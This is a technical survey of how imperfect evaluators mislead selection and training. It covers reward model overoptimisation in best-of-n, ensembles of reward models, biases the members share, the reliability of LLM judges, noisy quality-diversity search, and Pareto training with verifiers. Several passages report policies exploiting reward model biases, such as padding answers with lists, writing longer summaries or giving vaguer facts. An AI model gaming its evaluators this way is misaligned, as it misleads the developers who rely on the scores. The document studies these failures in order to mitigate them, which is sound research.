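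A mixture of options can also outperform every single option when one score must meet a minimum. Suppose the first score in the example by Elahi and colleagues must average at least 0.25. The best single option then has a second score of 0.25, while the even mixture reaches 0.5. Elahi and colleagues developed an algorithm that eliminates an option only after establishing that some mixture of the others dominates it. They proved that the cumulative loss from choosing dominated options grows only logarithmically with time.

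A developer who requires at least 61 on both goals must choose C if mixtures are not allowed. The mixture of B and D also meets this requirement on average, but it sends half of all requests to D, whose helpfulness is only 50, and half to B, whose safety is only 60. The mixture is acceptable if the requirement applies only to the average, but if it is meant to protect every user, C is still the only choice.

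### Persistent errors in the certified set

Every guarantee in this section concerns $\mu$, the mean of the scores, which includes the evaluator's persistent error. Suppose the scores given above for P and Q are their target qualities, but the reward model overrates Q's wordy answers by five points on both objectives. Q's mean scores are then (71, 61), compared with (70, 60) for P. A method with a 5% risk will reject P at least 95% of the time, which is correct by the method's own definition. The apparent gap is also one point instead of four, so separating the two by three standard errors takes 7,200 readings of each policy instead of 450.

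Votes have the same limitation. If users prefer a confident tone regardless of whether the answer is right, the win rates include that preference, and so does the result the algorithm certifies. A guarantee for a fixed list also doesn't cover what happened before the list existed, such as a developer privately testing many variants and entering only the one with the best score.

A developer can still draw conclusions about target quality with some outside information about the persistent errors. Suppose careful human ratings of a sample of answers suggest that the persistent errors of any two policies differ by at most $\beta$ points on each objective. If that bound holds, a policy whose mean scores are more than $\beta$ points above another's on every objective is truly better on all of them. A smaller lead could come from the persistent errors alone, and more readings would not rule that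 out.

Resolving differences much smaller than $\beta$ is therefore of little use. Auer's original method already lets the developer set a tolerance below which it need not resolve differences. With $\beta=5$, about 290 readings of each policy are enough to detect a difference of $\beta$ at three standard errors. The remaining budget would be better spent on more human ratings, or on evaluators with different biases, than on thousands more readings from the same reward model.

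## Experiments on selection by several reward models

A developer considering different evaluators instead of more readings needs to know how much the extra evaluators will help. Most experiments on this question involve selecting single answers instead of policies. In *best-of-n* sampling, a policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The winner's curse applies here as it does to checkpoints, but $n$ can be in the thousands, so the effects of heavy selection are easy to see. Figures below without a named source are original calculations.

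### Overoptimising a single reward model

The first systematic experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models much smaller than today's. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed quality ratings for far more answers than people could rate, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of the selected answers.

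As $n$ grew, the winners' proxy scores kept rising, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence, which describes how far the selected answers differ from the policy's ordinary ones. For best-of-n it is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, the gold score changes by

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

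where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. They chose this formula from results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the decline is slow. If quality peaks at 100 answers, it takes about five million to lose the whole gain. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

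Ordinary, normally distributed noise can't produce such a fall. As in the earlier calculation of the winner's curse, only a fraction of a measured lead is real, but that fraction is never negative, so stronger selection would always help a little.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to a different kind of error, where the reward model has learned a pattern that holds for ordinary answers but fails for unusual ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, but a reward model that keeps adding points for length will favour answers that are much too long. The earlier formulas for overstatement and regret assume errors unrelated to quality, so they describe a milder case.

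More recent tests on questions with known answers show the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model with 3 billion parameters answer school mathematics questions from GSM8K. When they selected answers with one reward model, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 answers per question. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

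### Ensembles and the mistakes their members share

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with five proxies instead of one. The five had the same training data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which set the last layer's starting values and the order of the data. The team compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance among the five.

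In some runs they also reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. When selecting from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the ensemble's mean score still led to overoptimisation, but selecting by its minimum score or with a variance penalty did not. Four or five members gave most of the benefit.

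Reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself to earn higher scores, also needed the usual penalty for KL divergence from the original policy. With the minimum or the variance rule, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimisation, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final score.

Ensembles handle random label errors well, because the errors can affect each member differently. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles using human comparisons. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five base models on general text with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each base model five times as a reward model for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models for each combination of size and task.

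The 25 models were almost equally good on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts at the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models each picked the best of the same 16 summaries, they picked different ones 60% of the time if their pretraining differed and 43% of the time if it was the same. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored that summary 2.2 points above the average. The gain was 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when scored by models with different pretraining. Fine-tuning the same base model again therefore produces a reward model that shares many of the first one's errors.

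A larger reward model then compared the best of 64 summaries with the policy's ordinary ones. Summaries chosen by a single model won 85.3% of the comparisons, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining and 90.0% for one whose members had different pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the average score of several reward models and found that some errors survived in every ensemble. In the human comparison data for a dialogue assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After training, about half of the assistant's answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. All the reward models in the ensemble favored these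 changes, so averaging could not remove them.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) has a theorem that looks more encouraging. Under assumptions the paper calls mild, averaging $n$ reward models brings the trained policy's reward to the ideal level at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. This can only be true if the models' errors cancel in the average, and a shared bias toward lists would not cancel.

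### Splitting error into a shared part and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab turned this contrast into a calculation. They put the scores of $J$ evaluators of one goal on a common scale and write evaluator $j$'s score for answer $a$ as

$$r_j(a)=q(a)+c_j+e_j(a).$$

Here $q(a)$ is target quality and $c_j$ is an offset that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The error $e_j(a)$ varies between answers and averages zero over them. A bias toward long answers that the reward models share is part of $e_j$, because it can change which answer is selected.

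The panel's average score is $q(a)+\bar c+\bar e(a)$, so selection depends on the errors only through their average $\bar e(a)$. What remains of each error, $e_j(a)-\bar e(a)$, sums to zero across the panel and has no effect on the average. It does make the evaluators disagree. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement by the variance of the scores around their average:

$$D(a)=\frac1J\sum_j\big(r_j(a)-\bar r(a)\big)^2.$$

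Suppose four evaluators with equal offsets make errors of 3, 1, 3 and 1 on an answer. Their average is 2 points too high, and the remaining errors of 1, −1, 1 and −1 give a disagreement of 1. If the four errors are treated as a vector, the component along (1, 1, 1, 1) shifts the average, and the perpendicular component appears as disagreement.

If each evaluator has error variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $r_{\text{ev}}$, the error variance of the average is $v=\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$, with the effective number of evaluators defined earlier. When the offsets are equal, the expected disagreement is

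$$E[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-r_{\text{ev}}),$$

and the two quantities add up to $\sigma^2$. For four evaluators with unit variance:

| Correlation between evaluators | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

The panel whose evaluators agree most has the least reliable average score, so a developer who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy would choose the wrong panel here. Disagreement also rises when one evaluator is stricter than the others on a given prompt, although lowering every answer's score by the same amount never changes which answer ranks first.

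Disagreement might still indicate where extra human labels would be useful. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained some policies on prompts with high disagreement and others on random prompts. The policies trained on high-disagreement prompts did slightly better in all three pairs of runs, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero (−0.023 to 0.069).

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

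The proof takes only a few lines. Pick any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the candidate answers. Now suppose that true quality is $q(a)+h(a)$ instead of $q(a)$, and that every evaluator's error is $e_j(a)-h(a)$ instead of $e_j(a)$. Then

$$[q(a)+h(a)]+c_j+[e_j(a)-h(a)]=r_j(a).$$

Every score stays the same, and so does every statistic computed from the scores, including disagreement. But the error of the panel's average changes from $\bar e(a)$ to $\bar e(a)-h(a)$. Both accounts fit the scores perfectly, so we can't tell from the scores which one is true.

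Adding another evaluator that agrees with the rest doesn't help decide between the two accounts, because its scores fit both. For that, the developer needs outside evidence about quality or an assumption about the form of the errors.

### How much a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab next ask how far the selected answer's score can exceed its quality. They assume that the tails of the average error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. Formally, $E[e^{\lambda\bar e}]\le e^{\lambda^2v/2}$ for every $\lambda$. With $K$ candidates and any $\lambda>0$,

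$$E\big[\max_k\bar e_k\big]\le\frac1\lambda\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}E\big[e^{\lambda\bar e_k}\big]\le\frac{\ln K}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The first step holds because the largest of $K$ positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Setting $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln K/v}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, at $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$. The winner's error is at most the largest error, so

$$E[\text{overstatement}]\le\bar c+\sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

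The bound on regret compares the winner $w$ with the truly best candidate $b$. The winner has at least as high an average score, so $q_w+\bar e_w\ge q_b+\bar e_b$, and the offset cancels. Therefore $q_b-q_w\le\bar e_w-\bar e_b$, which can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors. This gives

$$E[\text{regret}]\le2\sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

Neither argument needs the errors on different candidates to be independent. For unit error variance, zero average offset and 32 candidates, the first bound comes to:

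| Panel | $v$ | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 1 | 2.63 |
| Four evaluators, correlation 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.08 |
| Unlimited evaluators, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.86 |
| Four independent evaluators | 0.25 | 1.32 |

The size of the search has less influence than the correlation. Going from 32 candidates to 1,024 raises each bound by only 41%.

These are upper limits, and typical results can be much better. If quality is also normally distributed with unit variance, the four correlated evaluators overstate the winner's quality by about 1.0 on average, against a bound of 2.1, and the regret is about 0.45, against a bound of 4.2. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of candidates, and average regret never exceeded 12% of its bound. The regret formula is therefore useful for identifying which factors matter, but it predicts the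 actual amount of regret poorly.

### An audit of five reward models

Afrin and Shihab then tested five real reward models on GSM8K, where an answer is either right or wrong. The models came from three families, and three of them were versions of one architecture. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 questions. The researchers used 120 questions to fit the combination rules, 80 for a statistical guarantee described below, and 120 for the final test. They tried all 31 possible panels of the five models so that a difference between panel sizes would not merely reflect which models the panels included.

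Averaging the scores of the full panel of five improved selection only slightly, choosing a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced overstatement in the winning score by 0.107 on the scale of the scores (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

No other method reliably selected better answers than the plain mean of the five scores. The mean picked a correct answer on 12 of the 120 questions. The minimum, a penalty for disagreement and a weighting based on the estimated error covariances each did so on 13. CARE, a method that models influences common to several judges, did so on 11, and the reward model that had looked best on the fitting data did so on 9. That model also overstated the quality of its selected answers by 0.104 more than the mean did.

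The test could not have detected a modest advantage over the plain mean, because the language model got only 3% of its answers right and 76 of the 120 questions had no correct answer to choose. For the three rules with 13 correct selections, the interval for the difference from the plain mean ran from −1.7 to 4.2 points. These results support the plain mean as a reasonable default, but they don't show that the rules are equally good.

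The plain average does worse when evaluators differ widely in quality. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined 33 reward models and judges to select answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. Weighted combinations had success rates up to 11.2 points higher than the plain average. For example, if two evaluators have independent errors with variances 1 and 9, their plain average has variance 2.5, which is worse than the better evaluator alone. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce the variance to 0.9. Choosing such weights normally requires labelled data, so the advantage also depends on outside evidence.

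### Outside anchors and a guarantee that was too weak

An *anchor* is a measurement of quality from outside the panel, such as an answer key, a set of careful human ratings or another reward model. Suppose an anchor's score is $q(a)+\eta(a)$, where $\eta$ is an independent error with variance $\tau^2$. If the developer estimates each evaluator's error by subtracting the anchor's score from the evaluator's score, every estimate contains the same $-\eta(a)$. This noise looks like an error that all the evaluators share, so it adds $\tau^2$ to the estimated variance of their average error and leaves their disagreement unchanged.

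Afrin and Shihab correct this with two anchors. The developer calculates the panel's average error against each anchor and takes the covariance between the two results. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators' errors, they don't contribute to the covariance, which then equals $v$. In a simulation with $v=0.625$ and an anchor noise variance of 1, one anchor gave an estimate of 1.626 and two gave 0.623.

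Independence is a strong requirement. If both anchors make the same mistake as the panel, the shared error also drops out of the calculation, and the panel looks more accurate than it is. Two more reward models that overrate long answers would hide the bias the developer is trying to detect. An answer key paired with a reward model is safer than two reward models with similar training. Anchors from different families may also measure different things. Afrin and Shihab compared two such reward models and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

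They also wanted a guarantee that did not assume normal tails. For each of $m$ prompts, the method takes two answers and calculates how much the panel's error differs between them, once according to each anchor. Taking a difference removes the offset. Half the average product of the two differences estimates $v$, and a safety margin turns the estimate into an upper limit:

$$v^{U}=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i^{(1)}\Delta_i^{(2)}+C_1C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

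$C_1$ and $C_2$ are the largest differences that the scoring scales allow, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the limit is too low.

In the audit, $m$ was 80, both constants were 2 and $\delta$ was 2.5%. The median estimate of $v$ was 0.017, while the safety margin was 0.61. The limit was therefore large because of the small sample rather than the reward models. In all 855 combinations of panel, rule and search size, the guarantee permitted the largest error possible on the scale, so it added no information. Afrin and Shihab calculate that reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

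Even that might not have made the guarantee useful. If the developer knew that $v$ was exactly 0.017, the tighter of the two formulas would still permit an error of 2.9 with 32 candidates, above the maximum of 2. A low variance still allows rare, very large errors, and a search for the highest score is likely to find them.

### When the minimum or a penalty helps

Suppose five reward models each give a good answer 6 points. A worse answer, truly worth 4 points, gets 4 from four of the models and 16 from the fifth. Selecting by the mean picks the worse answer, because its mean is 6.4. Selecting by the minimum or the median picks the good one, as does subtracting a large enough penalty for disagreement. Conservative rules therefore help when one model greatly overrates an answer. But if all five models give the worse answer 7 points, its minimum is also 7 and there is no disagreement to penalize,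 so every rule selects it.

When no member makes such mistakes, the minimum is a noisier score than the mean. If the errors of five evaluators are independent, normal and equally large, the mean has 20% of a single evaluator's error variance. The minimum has 45%, because one score that is low by chance is enough to rule out a good answer.

The experiments fit this account fairly well. Reversed labels and 12,500 candidates gave Coste and colleagues many chances to find one model's large error, and the conservative rules did best. Eisenstein and colleagues selected from at most 64 answers. Their win rates for Reddit summaries, using ensembles with different pretraining, were:

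| Rule | Reward models with 220 million parameters | Reward models with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 85.3% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% |

The conservative rules did slightly better with the small models, which probably make more erratic mistakes, and slightly worse with the large ones. Using five models instead of one made much more difference than the choice of rule.

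Selecting by the minimum also requires scores that are comparable across reward models. Training on comparisons determines only the differences between a model's scores for answers to the same prompt, so all its scores for that prompt can shift by any constant. These constants don't affect selection by the mean, but they can change which model supplies the minimum. A model with consistently low scores could then determine every selection by itself. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the scores for each prompt near zero.

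A penalty can target unusual answers instead of disagreement. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on the policy's ordinary answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from the reward score. At 512 answers per question, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard it rose from 1.7% to 11.0%, but selecting by the penalty alone reached 22.1%.

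This penalty could catch an error that a whole panel shares, provided the error occurs on unusual answers. It does not contradict the proof above, because it assumes that reward models are less reliable on unusual answers, which cannot be inferred from scores alone. That assumption would be risky for comparing checkpoints, because a network trained on one checkpoint's answers might penalise a better checkpoint just for writing differently.

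### High correlation and poor choices

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that correlating an evaluator's scores with trusted ratings, a common check, can mislead about how well it selects answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from the voting site Chatbot Arena, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Choosing the answer with the highest score achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

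Most of the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts. Every model answered some prompts poorly, and both sets of scores were low on those prompts. That doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied.

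Landesberg found the same gap with five judges on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Rescaling the scores to match the reference raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but did not improve selection, because it hardly changes the order of the answers. Comparing answers directly sometimes did improve selection. On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking the judge which was better reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. In a stricter test that used four answers and counted all the tokens used, direct comparison did worse than separate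 scores.

The result of the check also depends on which candidates are included. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer for each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers. Testing an evaluator on checkpoints from the beginning and end of training would similarly overstate its usefulness, because developers usually have to choose between neighbouring checkpoints.

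### From answers to policies

All these experiments choose between answers to one prompt. Choosing a checkpoint is easier in one respect, because its score is an average over many prompts. Averaging reduces errors specific to single answers, and if every checkpoint answers the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty cancel. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be a suitable measure for ranking whole models, though bias in the judge may still distort the ranking.

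Averaging leaves the error that depends on a checkpoint's usual style. Suppose the panel's error on a single answer has a standard deviation of 10 points, including a style-dependent part with a standard deviation of 2 points. Over 400 prompts, the rest of the error shrinks to about 0.5 points, while the style-dependent part stays at 2. That part accounts for 4% of the error variance for single answers but about 94% for checkpoints. Studies of single answers may therefore miss the errors that matter most for choosing policies.

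The search bounds apply to checkpoints if $K$ is the number of checkpoints and $v$ describes how the panel's average error varies between them. For $K=20$ and $v=0.625$, the bound on overstatement is 1.9. Estimating $v$ is harder for checkpoints than for answers. A developer can collect thousands of answers, but a variance estimated from twenty checkpoints has a standard error of about 32%, even if the outside ratings are perfect.

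Training creates a more serious difficulty. Afrin and Shihab prove that their bounds still hold when each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones, provided that the average error of the next candidate, given everything seen so far, still has mean zero and tails no heavier than before. Independent answers from a fixed policy can meet this condition, but answers from a policy trained on the panel's scores probably won't, because training moves the policy towards whatever the panel overrates. In the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, lists were rare in the answers at first but appeared in half of them after training, so an estimate of the error from the early answers would have been of little use for the later ones.

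Developers can respond by remeasuring the errors on answers from the latest checkpoints, and they can also retrain the reward model during the run. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the law $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, splitting the run into $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model trained on fresh human comparisons, raises the final gold score by $\beta d\ln k$. This gain comes entirely from reducing the errors that grow with optimisation, while losses from ordinary noise, which affect $\alpha$, stay the same.

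### Panels for different goals

Everything above assumes that the evaluators are meant to measure the same quality $q$. If one scores helpfulness and another safety, a difference between their scores does not indicate error. Checkpoint A from the first example had a helpfulness of 90 and a safety of 40, and both scores could be correct. A penalty for disagreement would treat this trade-off as uncertainty and favour checkpoints with similar scores on both goals.

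Averaging the two scores gives the goals equal weight, while taking the minimum counts only the lower-scoring goal. A developer may want either rule, but neither corrects an evaluator's mistakes. To handle evaluator error separately from the choice of how to weigh the goals, a developer can use a separate panel of evaluators for each goal, combine the scores within each panel, and compare policies on the combined scores using Pareto dominance.

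The search bound also applies to this arrangement. With $K$ checkpoints and $m$ objectives there are $Km$ average errors, and the expected value of the largest is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln(Km)}$. For twenty checkpoints and three objectives, with $v=0.625$ for each objective, the bound is 2.3, compared with 1.9 for a single objective. The proof does not require the errors to be independent, so the bound still holds if the same quirk raises a checkpoint's scores for both helpfulness and safety.

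## Experiments that evolve or train policies on several scores

Imperfect scores can also affect how policies are made. An evolutionary search uses them to choose which robot controllers to keep and copy, and language model training uses them to choose which of the model's own answers it learns from. Figures below without a named source are original calculations.

### How one lucky episode fills a slot

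*Quality-diversity search* looks for a collection of policies that behave differently and each perform well. For example, an engineer may want a legged robot to have many gaits, so that it can still walk if it damages a leg. The most widely used algorithm, MAP-Elites, gives each policy two kinds of score. The policy's *fitness* measures performance, such as walking speed, and its *descriptor* records behaviour, such as the share of time each foot touches the ground.

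MAP-Elites divides the possible descriptors into a grid and keeps only the fittest controller in each cell. In every generation, it copies controllers from randomly chosen cells, mutates the copies and runs each one once. A copy enters the grid if its cell is empty or if it is fitter than the controller already there. The descriptor is not an objective, because no value of it is better than another, so a slow gait on three legs survives alongside a fast gait on four. Within a cell, however, selection is as elitist as in GSEMO.

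*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that sensor error can put the wrong controller in a cell. It can make a slow controller look like the fastest in its cell. It can also make a gait on four legs look like one on three. That controller then replaces the real three-legged gaits, which are all slower, and the collection loses a kind of behaviour it was meant to preserve.

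An occupant whose fitness was overestimated by chance is hard to replace. Suppose fitness readings have normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the occupant's reading is $2.5\sigma$ too high, which is typical for the best of a hundred equally good controllers. A new controller that is truly better by $\sigma$ has only about a 7% chance of replacing the occupant after a single run.

*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) describes another advantage of erratic controllers. A controller whose descriptor varies from run to run can land in several cells, so it and its copies are more likely to survive somewhere in the grid.

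### What re-evaluation takes away

To find out how much of a grid is luck, researchers run every controller in it many more times. They then put the controllers into an empty grid according to their average or median results. The sum of the fitness values in a grid is its QD-score, and the *QD-score loss* is the share of the original score that disappears:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{\text{original QD-score}-\text{corrected QD-score}}{\text{original QD-score}}.$$

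Suppose three cells hold controllers with recorded fitness values of 10, 8 and 6, for a total score of 24. When the controllers are re-evaluated, their fitness values are 7, 6 and 5, and the second turns out to belong in the first one's cell. That cell keeps only the fitter controller, so the corrected score is 7 + 5 = 12. The score falls by 50%, partly because the recorded fitness values were too high and partly because the second cell is now empty.

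Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, measured this loss on four simulated walking tasks. The robot's joints started each run in slightly different random positions. Each algorithm could use up to a million evaluations in its search, and the researchers then ran each surviving controller 50 times. All the algorithms lost part of their score. On three of the four tasks, MAP-Elites lost more than every other algorithm except Deep-Grid, which is described below. A version of MAP-Elites that ran each new controller ten times and averaged the results lost less than the standard version on all four tasks.

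Flageat and Cully used a robot arm, a six-legged robot and two simulated walkers called Walker and Ant. Each run used 256 to 16,384 evaluations per generation for up to 3,000 generations, or at most about 49 million evaluations. They then ran each surviving controller 512 times. MAP-Elites again had the largest losses. Even a version that generated new controllers at random had smaller losses than MAP-Elites on every task except Ant, and it also had a higher corrected score on Walker.

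Flageat and Cully attribute this to how MAP-Elites improves its controllers, which is by trying many near-copies of the same controller until one gets a lucky run. Random search rarely tries the same controller twice. A larger budget allows MAP-Elites more of these attempts, so extra computing power alone does not solve the problem.

A small loss means the recorded scores are accurate, but the controllers may still be poor. The extra runs also do not correct persistent errors, such as the wrong friction in the simulated floor.

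### Dividing runs between old and new controllers

Flageat and Cully found that the obvious remedy, running each new controller several times before it can enter the grid, did worse than plain MAP-Elites at 256 evaluations per generation. With a fixed budget, repeating runs means trying fewer new controllers. It also eliminates controllers that walk only occasionally, although a later mutation might have turned one into a reliable walker.

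Two other methods admit such controllers and filter them later. Deep-Grid keeps several controllers in each cell and lets any newcomer replace any of them, regardless of fitness. It favours fitter ones only when it chooses parents. A lucky score therefore can't keep a controller in the grid for long, and controllers that reliably return to the same cell gradually fill it. Archive-Sampling re-evaluates every controller in the grid once per generation and averages each controller's results. Deep-Grid performed best overall on the arm, the six-legged robot and Walker. On Ant, the hardest task, Archive-Sampling and a variant of it did better than all the others once the budget was large enough to re-evaluate the whole grid.

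That condition often fails. In the tests by Flageat, Huber and colleagues, two tasks had grids of 1,024 cells, and Archive-Sampling keeps up to two controllers per cell. Re-evaluating all of them could take 2,048 runs, but the budget was 1,024 per generation. Their method, Extract-ME, reserves a quarter of each generation's runs for controllers already in the grid. It removes these controllers, runs them again, adds the results to their records and makes them compete for a place on the same terms as new controllers. Each cell keeps up to eight controllers, and those ranked higher are more likely to be run again. Extract-ME did at least as well as the best existing method on every task, and better on Ant.

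They also added the same mechanism to PGA-MAP-Elites, which uses reinforcement learning to improve some of its controllers. Both versions had 128 runs per generation. The original used all of them to try new controllers, while the modified version used 96 for new controllers and 32 to repeat old ones. The modified version had a higher corrected score on all three walking tasks, so the repeated runs were more useful than the new controllers they replaced. The elite-resampling experiments described earlier support a similar conclusion.

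### Consistency as a second objective

Repeated runs also show how much a controller's behaviour varies. A user may prefer a robot that reliably reaches its target over a faster one that sometimes falls. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2024) treats expected fitness and consistency of behaviour as two objectives.

An earlier method replaced the controller in a cell only if the new one was at least as good on both fitness and consistency. This dominance rule keeps only one controller per cell, and it can get stuck. In a test designed to show this, controllers of intermediate fitness were inconsistent, so the search had to accept a temporary loss of consistency to reach better ones, which the rule never allowed.

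The researchers tried two ways around this. In the first, the user states in advance how much fitness a given gain in consistency is worth. In the second, each cell holds a Pareto front of controllers, and the user chooses among them after the search. When both methods ran every new controller 32 times, the second had higher corrected scores on the six-legged robot, Walker and Ant tasks, although the evidence was strong only for Walker. It scored higher even though the researchers used the same stated preference to pick one controller per cell at the end. Keeping the alternatives probably gave the search more useful parents.

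All the versions with 32 runs per controller still did poorly on Ant. With 16,384 runs per generation, they could try only 512 new controllers, while Archive-Sampling could try 14,336. But Archive-Sampling starts with two runs of each controller, which is very few for estimating consistency. If behaviour on one measure is normally distributed, about one controller in five will look at least four times as consistent as it is, and selection favours those controllers. In simple tests with known answers, the versions based on Archive-Sampling misjudged consistency more often.

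### Pareto comparisons between a language model's answers

All the robot studies above measured noise by rerunning policies. The language-model studies below mostly use automatic checks and treat the results as correct.

*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on Pareto comparisons between its own answers. Each answer goes through several pass-or-fail checks, called verifiers. For example, a program may have to give the right output for each of several inputs.

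The usual method turns the verdicts into one reward. An *all-pass* reward is 1 if an answer passes every check and 0 otherwise, while a *pass-rate* reward is the share of checks passed. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If no answer passes every check, every all-pass reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The pass rate avoids this, but it always rewards passing two checks more than passing one, whichever checks they are.

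Suppose three programs get the verdicts (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The first dominates the third, and the second is incomparable with both. The new method, POLPO, trains the model to rank the first program above the third but not to rank the second against either.

To do this, it gives each answer $y_i$ to a prompt $x$ a score based on how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

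$$s_i=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed starting policy and $\beta$ sets the scale. The Plackett–Luce model turns the scores into probabilities of complete rankings. It fills the places from the top, choosing each answer with probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$ among those left. The probability of a ranking $\rho$ of $N$ answers is therefore

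$$P(\rho)=\prod_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{e^{s_{\rho_k}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N}e^{s_{\rho_j}}}.$$

POLPO adds up the probabilities of all rankings that agree with every Pareto comparison, and training maximises the logarithm of this sum:

$$\ln\sum_{\rho\ \text{compatible}}P(\rho).$$

In the example, three of the six possible rankings put the first program above the third. Their probabilities add up to $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_3})$. The second program's score cancels out, so the comparison has no effect on it.

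The sum treats comparisons jointly. If one program dominates two others and all scores are equal, the probability that it comes first is 1/3. Multiplying the two pairwise probabilities of 1/2 would treat the comparisons as independent and give 1/4. For eight answers, the calculation can work through at most 256 subsets instead of all 40,320 possible rankings. In the coding experiments, it added less than 0.1% to the training time.

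### The FizzBuzz test

Yamashita and colleagues first tested the method on a small version of FizzBuzz, a common programming exercise, where they could calculate the exact probability of success. The program must return "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and the input itself otherwise. The policy fills in three branches, each with a divisor and an output, and the program uses the first branch whose divisor divides the input. Each input from 1 to 60 is a separate check.

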